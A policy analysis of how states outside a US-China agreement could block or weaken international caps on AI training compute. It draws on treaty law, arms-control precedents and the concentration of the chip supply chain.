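# How Third-Party States Can Block or Undermine International Controls on AI Compute

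## What compute controls are and which states stand outside them

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. A compute control is any rule that limits who may make, buy, hold or use the chips that supply compute, or how much compute a developer may use in one training run. Some controls already exist, mainly American restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. Researchers who worry about dangerous AI have proposed much stronger controls, under an international agreement in which the leading AI countries would also limit their own training.

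Proposals for international controls on AI compute usually have the United States and China lead the agreement. This report uses "third-party states" to mean the other 190 or so, whether or not they join. A few of them make machines or materials that are essential for producing advanced chips. Others host large data centres, and some might eventually train the systems that the leading powers had agreed not to build. Whether third-party states could stop or weaken an agreement depends first on what it would control and why.

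### Why chips

Engineers measure a training run in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. During the run, software repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, until the model performs well. An H100, the Nvidia chip used as the usual unit of comparison in this debate, can do about 10^15 operations a second at its rated peak in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, though half of that is a good result in practice. At half the peak, one H100 would need more than sixty years for a run of 10^24 FLOP, and a thousand would need about 23 days.

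*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues for controlling chips because frontier AI development takes thousands of them, and they are expensive and specialised. Collections of that size leave purchase records and draw a lot of electricity, which intelligence agencies can look for. The supply chain is also narrow. According to a *Summary* of the proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian research group where Scher and his colleagues work, Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Inspectors trying to track software would have no comparable traces or supply chain to monitor.

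A finished model is a file of weights, and anyone who holds the file can copy it for the price of storage. Running the model also takes far less hardware than training it. Scher and colleagues estimate that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5×10^24 FLOP, enough to keep a thousand H100s busy for nearly four months. OpenAI designed the finished model to run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, such as an H100. Serving millions of users at once still takes many chips, but a state that wants a few copies for its own purposes needs far fewer.

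So a limit on compute works mainly before a model exists. A state that already has the weights of a strong model, stolen or freely downloaded, keeps them whatever the great powers later agree about chips. The limit also becomes less effective over time because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less computation, so a state outside an agreement needs fewer and fewer chips to train a model of any given ability.

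### Export controls and compute caps

A government that imposes an export control denies chips to others and goes on training as before. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on 16 November to also target data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent chips. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the change.

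President Trump went further at a press briefing on 20 November, saying he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the country and announcing penalties for those that try, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he carries this out, countries that hoped to host American data centres will lose the chance before any international agreement exists.

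A compute cap differs from export controls in that its members accept a ceiling on their own training. No international cap exists, so nearly all practical experience with controlling AI chips comes from export controls, and it probably carries over only in part. Today, a middleman who gets restricted chips to a Chinese company earns a margin on the sale. Under a cap, the reward for evasion could be larger, because the leading developers would have stopped at the ceiling and anyone still training above it could hope to overtake them. However, a cap would also make evasion harder in one respect, because China would help enforce limits that it now has strong reasons to get around.

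### The fullest proposal for a cap

The plan that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need approval and would have to accept monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could train freely below 10^22. MIRI also lists a ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Post-training is the further training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant or agent.

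These numbers are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10^24 FLOP, and by 2025 developers had trained an estimated 30 models with more than 10^25, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4. The ban would cover new runs of a size that several companies had already completed. Scher and colleagues argue for low limits because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and a limit set too high could be disastrous. They also want a margin because they expect better algorithms to make a 10^24 model more capable by the time any agreement takes effect.

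To make its limits checkable, the proposal would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. An H100-equivalent is the amount of AI chips that matches the performance of one H100. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university laboratory owns. The limit is this low because a much larger cluster could break the ban on big training runs within weeks. At half their peak rate, sixteen H100s would reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks but would need four years to reach the ban's threshold of 10^24. Someone who stayed just within the limit could therefore avoid reporting a run but would struggle to evade the ban. With a thousand unmonitored chips, worth about $31 million at the same price, they could reach the ban's threshold in a little over three weeks. That is not a large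 sum for most states, although the resulting model would fall well short of today's best.

An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would run these controls. It would decide unanimously, so each country would hold a veto. Under the council, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips and verify how their owners use them. A training run in the monitored range would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. Other member states could request short-notice inspections and send staff to the division that oversees research restrictions, but only the council could approve amendments. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can act quickly, but they expect that it might grow to include states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development". This gives a third-party state with something to withhold a good reason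 to make its leverage known.

The plan still needs nearly every state to take part. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without global enforcement, the next closest actor would probably catch up in a couple of years. They think a coalition led by both powers could bring in nearly all other states through its influence and, where that fails, through inducements and pressure. Much of the plan depends on this political forecast, which has no direct precedent.

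The estimate of a couple of years is also uncertain. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they could not follow so closely. Followers train on the outputs of leading models, copy proven techniques, and sometimes steal secrets, so they have less to copy when the leader slows down. ChinaTalk uses this to argue that the United States could slow its own developers, for instance by limiting their compute, without necessarily needing an agreement with China. The same reasoning should apply to third-party states, most of which are further behind, so they would take longer to catch up. A halt meant to last decades would still be vulnerable, because a slow follower with enough chips would eventually catch up.

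An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), set its "Moratorium Threshold" at the same 10^24 FLOP as Scher and his co-authors. Above a lower "Danger Threshold" of 10^21, developers would have to show that they followed safety rules. Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, took principles from the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons. Any state could sign, and members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds. They would negotiate an enforcement agency later, and until then each state would report its own large concentrations of advanced hardware. The draft has no two-power council and no fixed limit on the size of a private cluster. It is also already dated, because it counts only 32-bit operations, while developers now do most training in shorter number formats. Read literally, it could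 leave much of a modern training run uncounted.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, and compute limits have so far played no part in what they have announced. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported in late September that the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue, while the Chinese government was courting the rest of the world with open-source models. After Trump's summit with Xi Jinping that week, the White House announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a communication channel for serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's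 name for AI in general.)

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement of who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

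Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The evidence for this agreement is Bessent's own account. VOA found no mention of it in any written statement from the talks. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry spoke only of keeping AI under human control and named no limits on military systems. The idea extends Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Biden that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

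Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details. The announcement is hard to interpret because he had declared in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A fourth meeting between the two presidents was due at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

MIRI's sketch of how the two powers might work towards a cap puts secure channels between officials and advance notice of large training runs early, and negotiated limits on training later. By that measure, the incident channel is a small but real step. But the two governments moved further apart on compute itself in November, when the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

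The latest calls for restraint come from AI companies, and they don't propose a compute cap either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it. He wants legislation, but he would rather block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety than cap computing power, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language report *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He would keep American chip export controls. On the same day, 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence, as Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported. An agreement built on capability thresholds would still have to reach developers in third-party states, and inspectors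 would find it harder to detect a model's abilities from outside than a warehouse full of chips.

### The roles a third-party state can hold

A state's power over an agreement depends on its role in making and using chips, as well as on whether it has signed. A supplier state controls an input that chip production needs, as the Netherlands does through ASML. A host state has AI chips on its territory, whoever owns or rents them. The Commerce Department's November rule targeted cases where the chips are in one country and the user is in another. A transit state is on the route that chips, materials or fuel take to another country, and it can inspect the cargo closely or let it through unchecked.

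A target state is one whose access to compute a control is designed to deny or ration. China is a target under American export controls, but would be a joint leader under the plan of Scher and colleagues. Which states count as third parties therefore depends on the agreement.

Membership is separate from these roles. A non-party is any state that has not joined, and a holdout is a non-party that refused the members' invitation to join. One state can fit several categories. Malaysia assembles and tests chips for foreign companies and also hosts large data centres. If traders re-exported chips through its ports, it would be a transit state too. If it refused to join a cap, it would be a holdout but would keep the bargaining power its other roles gave it, whereas a holdout with no chips, suppliers or useful ports would have very little.

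### Blocking, undermining and nullifying

A state blocks an agreement by keeping it from starting or making it stop working. No third-party state would have a formal veto under the two-member council, because the United States and China could adopt and amend the rules between themselves. A third-party state could still block the agreement in practice if the two countries needed something that only it could provide, such as access to factories whose output they had promised each other to track.

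Undermining an agreement means making it less effective. A host state can do this by letting a few hundred chips run unmonitored, and a transit state can do it by letting shipping crates through customs unopened. The agreement's members can continue their inspections, but at a higher cost and with less confidence in the results.

An outsider nullifies an agreement by stopping it from achieving its purpose, even if every member still complies. Which acts are enough depends on that purpose. Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence before it is safe, so one successful project in any country would nullify their agreement. If the United States and China wanted only to stop racing each other, an outside project might merely undermine their agreement as long as it stayed well behind them. Undermining an agreement can also lead to its nullification. Members who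 come to believe that an outsider is about to succeed have a reason to leave, which the draft allows on twelve months' notice, and if enough of them leave, the agreement stops working even if the outsider never had a chance.

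## Refusing consent: treaty law, entry into force and consensus rules

A third-party state's simplest option is to stay out of a compute agreement, and international law protects that choice. Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties provides that a treaty creates no duties or rights for a "third State", meaning any state that is not a party to the treaty, without that state's consent. Malaysia would no longer be a third State in this sense once it joined a compute cap, even though it would not be one of the two powers leading the cap.

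Under the convention, a non-party takes on a duty only if the members meant the treaty to create that duty and the non-party accepts it in writing. If the members offer it a right, it is presumed to agree until it indicates otherwise.

A government can also accept inspections without joining the main treaty. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status would make membership awkward. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. A government negotiating a side agreement like this would have more say over its terms than an ordinary treaty member would have under a council of two.

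The commentary *Article 34* traces the consent rule to the sovereignty of states and to a Latin maxim that agreements neither harm nor benefit outsiders, but warns that the rule is not absolute. The maxim is plainly too strong as a description of what treaties do to outsiders. Members of a compute cap could promise each other never to sell AI chips to non-parties, which would hurt non-parties a good deal without placing them under any legal duty. But members cannot create a right to enter a non-party's territory. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives a country 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site, but a non-party that kept them out would not be breaking any promise.

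Members can pressure a reluctant state to sign a treaty, but Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids any treaty obtained by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. A group of developing countries at the Vienna conference wanted the article to cover economic pressure too, but the conference only condemned such pressure in a separate declaration. Consent obtained through sanctions is therefore generally valid.

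### Binding a state that refuses

According to the commentary *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025), members of the UN's International Law Commission hardly disputed the principle of consent when they drafted a matching article for a later convention, on treaties involving international organisations. They argued mostly about the principle's consequences and exceptions. Customary law and the UN Security Council are the two routes around consent that matter for compute.

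Article 38 allows a treaty rule to become custom, which binds states whether or not they have ratified the treaty. States must generally follow the rule because they think the law requires it. The International Court of Justice set a high standard for this in a 1969 case about the North Sea seabed. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that West Germany had to accept a boundary rule from a 1958 convention that it had signed but never ratified. The court disagreed, and required extensive and nearly uniform practice, including by the states whose interests the rule specially affected.

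That standard would favour the larger holdouts. A training limit specially affects countries with many AI chips, and if several of them kept training above it, no custom could form. Even if one did form, a state that had objected openly from the start might not be bound by it. A broad norm against building superintelligence could perhaps become custom after some decades. I doubt that a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP could, since its own proposers expect to revise the number.

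The Security Council can bind states much faster than a new treaty can. UN members have agreed to carry out its binding decisions, which prevail over their other treaty obligations. In 2004 it used this power to order every state to pass laws keeping weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups. A resolution ordering every state to register its large chip clusters would be similar. North Korea is the usual example of the Council acting against a state that has rejected a treaty. It had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the Council still imposed sanctions after it tested a nuclear device in 2006. The sanctions did not prevent five more tests.

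A binding decision of the UN Security Council needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from a permanent member. Britain, France and Russia hold vetoes alongside the United States and China, so any of these three third-party states could stop the two leading powers from using the Council to make their agreement binding on all states. Any seven members could also stop it by not voting in favour. The United States and China could still keep the agreement between themselves.

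### How a treaty's starting rule creates vetoes

The legal power to block an agreement comes mostly from its own text, especially the entry-into-force clause, which specifies whose ratification is required before the treaty binds anyone. Under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty without this clause enters into force only when every negotiating state has consented to be bound, unless those states agree otherwise.

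The closing articles of the draft by Scher and colleagues cover revision, withdrawal and duration, but they do not set the number of ratifications needed for entry into force. Under the default rule, every state that helped negotiate the text would have to consent first. If the United States and China wrote the final text alone and invited others to join later, only those two would need to consent. If fifty governments helped write it and nobody added a rule on entry into force, any one of them could block it.

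The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear test explosions, shows how badly a deliberately designed entry-into-force clause can go wrong. The treaty will enter into force 180 days after 44 named states have all ratified it. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament organisation, says they were the members of the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, that had nuclear power or research reactors. Britain, China and Russia wanted such a list because they did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel stayed free to test.

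Thirty years later, the treaty still lacks ratification by nine of the 44 states. The conference of states that promotes its entry into force listed them in its *Draft Final Declaration and Measures to Promote the Entry into Force* (2025). China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but have no ratification in place. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. The list was unchanged at the end of August 2026, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Tonga had just become the 179th state to ratify, but it is not one of the 44, so its ratification did not bring the treaty closer to entering into force.

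The list of states whose missing ratifications keep the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty from entering into force has grown. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification on 3 November 2023. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, notes that Russia cited the United States' failure to ratify the treaty, which the Senate rejected 51–48 in 1999. When a treaty can't enter into force until every required state ratifies, each holdout can use the others as an excuse.

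The treaty has still achieved a lot without entering into force. In November 1996 its signatories set up a Preparatory Commission to build the monitoring network before the treaty took effect. By the end of 2025 the commission had certified 293 of 321 planned stations, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). One of the newest is in China, which has not ratified. States have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, fewer than twelve of them in the past three decades. The nine missing ratifications have kept the ban from becoming binding law, but nearly all of those nine states have observed it for most of that period.

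Two weaknesses remain while the treaty is not in force. The network can detect an explosion, but inspectors cannot demand to visit the suspected site. States can also resume testing more easily without a legally binding ban, and in late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to do so.

I would not expect a compute cap stuck at the same stage to do as well. The established nuclear powers had already tested hundreds of times and could maintain their weapons without new explosions, whereas AI developers gain from each larger training run. Training a model is also harder to detect from abroad than a nuclear test, which causes tremors in other countries, and inspectors would need access to the data centre to be sure what its chips were doing. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows negotiators to apply a cap provisionally before it enters into force. But unless they agree otherwise,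 a state can end provisional application for itself by giving notice that it does not intend to join.

Other arms treaties have had much less demanding conditions for entry into force. The Non-Proliferation Treaty needed ratification by Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and any 40 other signatories. It entered into force in 1970 without France and China, which both had nuclear weapons and joined only in 1992. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 states. Hungary became the 65th in October 1996, and the convention entered into force 180 days later, in April 1997. The United States, which had the second-largest declared stockpile, ratified four days before it took effect. Russia, which had the largest, ratified that November. Neither country could have delayed the convention by refusing to ratify, and both had a reason to take part when its members began setting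 up inspections.

A compute agreement could copy the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's formula by requiring ratification by the United States, China and any forty other states. No third-party state could then block its entry into force alone. But forty small states with hardly any chips would satisfy the clause, so the agreement could enter into force without covering most of the large data centres outside the United States and China.

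### A veto hidden in Antarctica

A clause can also give states a veto without naming them. In June 1988 the states that manage Antarctica adopted a convention to regulate mining there. Australia announced in May 1989 that it would not sign, and France soon took the same position. The convention never entered into force. Australia and France could stop it only because of how the negotiators had written Article 62, though the case is often cited as one of two determined states blocking an agreement that the rest had spent six years negotiating.

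That article required ratification by 16 of the 20 states with decision-making rights at the final negotiating session, including at least 11 developed and 5 developing countries. Australia and France could not have blocked the convention on those numbers, because 18 states would have remained, 12 of them developed. They each had a veto because the 16 also had to include every state needed to set up the convention's institutions for every area of Antarctica. The convention provided for a regulatory committee in each area opened to mining, and the committee had to include any state with a territorial claim there. Australia claims about 42% of the continent. France claims only a thin wedge inside the Australian sector, but no committee for that wedge could exist without France. By the same reasoning, each of the other five claimant states had a veto, and so did the United States and the Soviet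 Union, which had reserved seats on every committee.

Australia and France, where opposition to mining in Antarctica was strong, wanted more protection than the convention offered and campaigned for a complete ban. In 1991 the Antarctic states signed a protocol in Madrid that prohibited mining. It needed ratification by all 26 states that by then had decision-making rights, which took until January 1998. Even a requirement this strict can be met when the governments concerned want the result, and states sometimes block a weak agreement to get a stronger one.

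Compute negotiators could easily repeat the 1988 drafting by accident. A clause that delayed an agreement's start until its members could "track all new AI chips" would give a veto to every government whose cooperation the tracking needed, even though it would sound like a technical condition.

### Counting compute instead of countries

Negotiators could instead require that the ratifying states together hold a minimum share of the world's compute. Suppose five states hold all of it: A has 60%, B 15%, C 10%, D 8% and E 7%. Each state's power depends on the minimum the negotiators set.

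| Share needed to start | States that can block alone | Most compute that can be outside at the start |
|---|---|---|
| At least 95% | A, B, C, D and E | None |
| At least 90% | A and B | 10% (C stays out) |
| At least 80% | A | 18% (C and D stay out) |

A state can block alone if the other states' combined share is below the threshold. At a 95% threshold, even E has a veto, because the other four hold only 93%. At 90%, C has no veto because the others hold exactly 90%, and the smaller D and E have none either. At 80%, B also loses its veto, because the others hold 85%.

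Small states can regain the power to block by acting together. At 90%, any two of C, D and E can block. At 80%, blocking takes all three, or B and any one of them. If the threshold is lowered from 95% to 80%, a government that wants to stop the agreement therefore has to find partners, and the members may be able to win one of them over with concessions.

The last column shows the drawback. Suppose the world total were ten million H100-equivalents. C's 10% would be a million chips, and if C could run them as one cluster at half their peak rate, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in about half an hour. Even ten thousand chips, a thousandth of the total, would need only a little over two days. An agreement meant to keep everyone below that ceiling would fail if C stayed outside it and trained, even with 90% of the world's compute covered. The right coverage threshold depends on how much outside training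 the agreement can tolerate and still serve its purpose.

Climate negotiators have tried a clause of this type. To enter into force, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 needed 55 parties, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36% and Russia for about 17%, so at first neither could block the protocol alone. When the United States pulled out in 2001, the remaining industrialised countries without Russia accounted for less than 47%, which gave Russia a veto that nobody had planned. Russia ratified in 2004, a few months after the European Union had agreed to terms for its entry into the World Trade Organization. President Putin publicly linked the two. The protocol entered into force in February 2005.

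Kyoto used emissions from a fixed past year, but shares of compute change quickly. If a compute treaty's clause used current holdings, D in the invented example with a 90% bar could gain a veto by importing enough chips to raise its share above 10%. Negotiators would also have to decide whether to count chips by the owner's country or by location. That choice would determine whether a data centre in D owned by a company from A adds to A's share or D's.

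Once a treaty has entered into force, members lose this form of leverage. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number needed for entry into force, unless the text provides otherwise. If B joined at the 90% bar and then left, the cap would remain legally in force for the others, though they might decide it was no longer worth keeping.

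### Bodies that decide by consensus

States can also use vetoes during negotiations and in a regime's daily operation. The Conference on Disarmament has 65 members and works by consensus, even when deciding what to discuss. In 1995 it agreed on a mandate to negotiate a ban on producing fissile material, the highly enriched uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons. In May 2009 it agreed on a programme of work that included these talks, but Pakistan then blocked the steps needed to begin them and has done so ever since. Pakistan argues that a halt to new production would freeze India's advantage in existing stocks. Its objection hardened after the main nuclear exporters exempted India from their trade restrictions in 2008, because India could then import fuel for its power reactors and keep more of its own uranium for weapons.

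Other governments have worked around the deadlock without ending it. The UN General Assembly set up a group of experts in 2014 and a preparatory group in 2017, each with 25 members, to study what a treaty might contain, but gave neither a mandate to negotiate one. Britain, France, Russia and the United States have each announced that they no longer produce fissile material for weapons. These steps do not restrain Pakistan or India, whose production was a major reason for wanting a treaty.

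India blocked the test-ban treaty in the same Geneva forum in 1996, so Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. This got around India's veto over the negotiation, but India can still stop the treaty from entering into force. Supporters of a fissile-material treaty could move their talks in the same way or write a treaty among themselves, but they have been reluctant because a treaty without Pakistan would leave the main problem unsolved. A state outside a compute agreement could make nearly the same argument as Pakistan, since a training cap would also freeze the lead of whoever had trained the most before it started.

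Consensus has been less of an obstacle in export controls. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states, keeps common lists of weapons and sensitive civilian technology, including equipment for making chips. Each member decides under its own laws what to license. China is not a member, but Russia is, and it blocked most additions to the lists after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The other members responded by adopting the same new controls nationally. In September 2024 the United States added controls on quantum computers and advanced chip-making equipment, and it exempted exports to many countries with equivalent rules from the new licensing requirements. Britain, Japan and several other countries had already introduced similar controls. The European Union added a comparable set to its common list in 2025.

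This worked because the states that made the equipment mostly agreed and needed nothing from Russia except its vote. It also caused some delay and left a patchwork of national rules, with gaps that a careful buyer can look for. The case is somewhat encouraging for proposers of a compute agreement, as long as the state refusing consent has nothing else they need.

The Security Council's monitoring of North Korea falls somewhere between the two. From 2009 a Panel of Experts investigated violations of the UN sanctions and reported to the Council. In March 2024 Russia, which was receiving North Korean munitions for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the panel's renewal. Thirteen members voted for renewal and China abstained. The panel stopped work at the end of April.

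Russia could not lift the sanctions on its own. They have no expiry date, so lifting them would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. But the panel's mandate expired each year unless the Council renewed it, so Russia was able to close the panel by vetoing a renewal.

In October 2024, eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, announced a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its first report, published in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. The team can draw on its members' intelligence and publish without Russian approval. But the old panel had included Russian and Chinese experts and worked under the Council's authority, so its findings were harder to dismiss as the opinion of North Korea's opponents. Inspections under a compute agreement would lose credibility in a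 similar way if one member could end the inspectors' mandate and only that member's rivals continued the work.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran kept permanent members of the UN Security Council from using their veto to block the return of sanctions. If a participating state complained that Iran was breaking its commitments, the old UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote and so bring the sanctions back. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025. Russia and China could not prevent the sanctions from returning in September, although both refused to recognise them. A compute agreement could use the same rule for inspections, which would continue unless the members agreed to stop them.

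The two published versions of the draft superintelligence treaty divide this power differently. Scher and colleagues leave amendments to a two-member council. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, creates a council of fifteen, with five seats for the permanent members of the Security Council. A majority can approve inspections or change the training thresholds, so neither the United States nor China could veto these decisions alone. However, the council needs ten members present to act, so six could stall it by staying away.

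Amending the main text would be much harder, because every party would have to accept the change. Even an amendment that the council recommended would fail if one party rejected it within ninety days. The smallest member, with no AI chips, could therefore block an amendment to deal with a new method of building AI. Members who wanted stricter rules might still adopt them among themselves, which Article 41 of the Vienna Convention allows if the treaty does not forbid it and the other parties' rights are unaffected. The two-member version avoids the problem only while the council stays small. If the United States and China gave a supplier state a seat to win its cooperation, that state would also gain a veto.

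## Supplier states and the chip supply chain

States that supply the chip industry can have leverage that doesn't come from a treaty. The MIRI Technical Governance Team says Taiwan and the Netherlands control crucial links in the supply chain. But a large market share doesn't always give a government much power over customers, and suppliers depend on others too.

### What makes a supplier a chokepoint

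Global networks tend to form around a few hubs because companies gain by connecting to whoever already has the most connections. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that a state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or shut others out of it (the chokepoint effect). A state with a hub on its territory can do these things only if its laws let it direct the company that runs the hub. The United States, for example, could make internet companies hand over information but had no legal means of making them cut another country off.

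TSMC's order books show who orders most of the world's AI chips and in what quantities. If Taiwan kept those records from inspectors, it would weaken a compute agreement even if chip shipments continued.

Fishman's *How to Fight an Economic War* (2026) warns against treating every dependence as a chokepoint. In January 2020 the United States bought about three-quarters of its medical masks from China, and American shelves emptied when China kept more for itself. Within a year, American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. China's market share gave it no lasting power because masks were too easy to replace. Chips are much harder to replace. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, explains in EconoFact's *The Risks and Rewards from International Supply Chains* (2026) that buyers can usually get a commodity from another country, but replacing one microchip with another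 takes a long time.

A supplier state holds a chokepoint if it has a large share of supply, buyers would run out of stock long before they could replace it, and its government can direct the companies concerned. Suppose a buyer has enough stock for *K* months of full use and loses a supplier that met a share *s* of its needs. Because the other suppliers keep delivering, the stock lasts *K/s* months. If the buyer needs *R* months to replace the lost supply, the shortage lasts *R − K/s* months. A buyer with six months of stock that loses 90% of its supply runs out in under seven months, and if replacement takes five years, the shortage lasts more than four years. If the buyer loses only 30%, the same stock lasts twenty months, by which time other suppliers may have expanded.

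A chip factory uses up its chemicals quickly, but its installed machines can keep working for many years, so a ban on new machine sales limits growth more than current output. Withdrawing maintenance reduces output sooner. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), two Chinese memory makers have stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion, but without ASML's maintenance Chinese factories would produce fewer usable chips within 12 to 18 months.

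### The chain link by link

An American company such as Nvidia designs an AI chip and sends the pattern to TSMC. TSMC coats a silicon wafer with light-sensitive chemicals, prints part of the pattern with a lithography machine, etches it, and repeats this for dozens of layers. The finished processor goes into a package with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough that the processor is not left idle. Printing the finest layers requires extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. Older machines use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a much longer wavelength and prints coarser patterns.

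The table's design share comes from Fishman. Its figures for fabrication, lithography and memory come from the notes to the treaty draft on the If Anyone Builds It website.

| Link | Where | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | United States | Nvidia has over 85% of the market |
| Fabrication of the most advanced processors | Taiwan | TSMC has about 90% |
| EUV lithography machines | Netherlands | ASML is the only maker |
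| Optics for EUV machines | Germany | Zeiss is ASML's only supplier |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, United States | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate |
| Chemicals and other tools | Japan | Several companies, with near-monopolies in some products |

The AI chip supply chain is far more concentrated than the one for nuclear technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control, compared with one to three companies at many steps of the AI chip supply chain.

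Control over chip design gives power to the United States, which would be leading the agreement anyway. Design is also the easiest part of the supply chain to replace, since a country with good engineers can design an adequate chip of its own, though it would have more trouble finding a factory to make it.

Most designers have their chips made by TSMC. It took 72.5% of all contract chipmaking sales in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), compared with 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC. Its share of the most advanced processors is higher, and most AI chips come from a production process that only two or three plants are likely to support. Competitors would need years to build equivalent plants and longer to run them well. TSMC has produced advanced chips in Arizona since late 2024, which gives the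 United States a partial substitute, but most of the capacity is still in Taiwan. If supply stopped, buyers could keep using the chips they already have, but only for a few years before the chips wore out or became obsolete.

ASML would take even longer to replace. Chinese companies can't buy its EUV machines, so SMIC makes AI processors on DUV machines by printing the finest layers in several passes. Only about 40% of the chips made this way work, compared with the usual 80%, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. SMIC needs about twice as many wafers to get the same number of working chips. David Dai of the brokerage Bernstein thinks Chinese chipmakers can't shrink their circuits any further with the tools they have. ASML's chief executive said in December 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind in chipmaking, according to Tom's Hardware's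 *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment*. Reports a year later of a Chinese EUV prototype suggest that China could catch up sooner, though the prototype had not yet produced working chips.

ASML in turn depends on Zeiss for its lenses and mirrors, which gives Germany as much power over the supply of new EUV machines as the Netherlands has. Germany attracts much less attention, perhaps because Zeiss sells these mirrors only to ASML and so has no Chinese customers for them.

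South Korea has two of the three big makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the third, the American company Micron, could not quickly replace their output. But buyers can stockpile HBM, as Chinese companies did in 2024 before the United States restricted sales.

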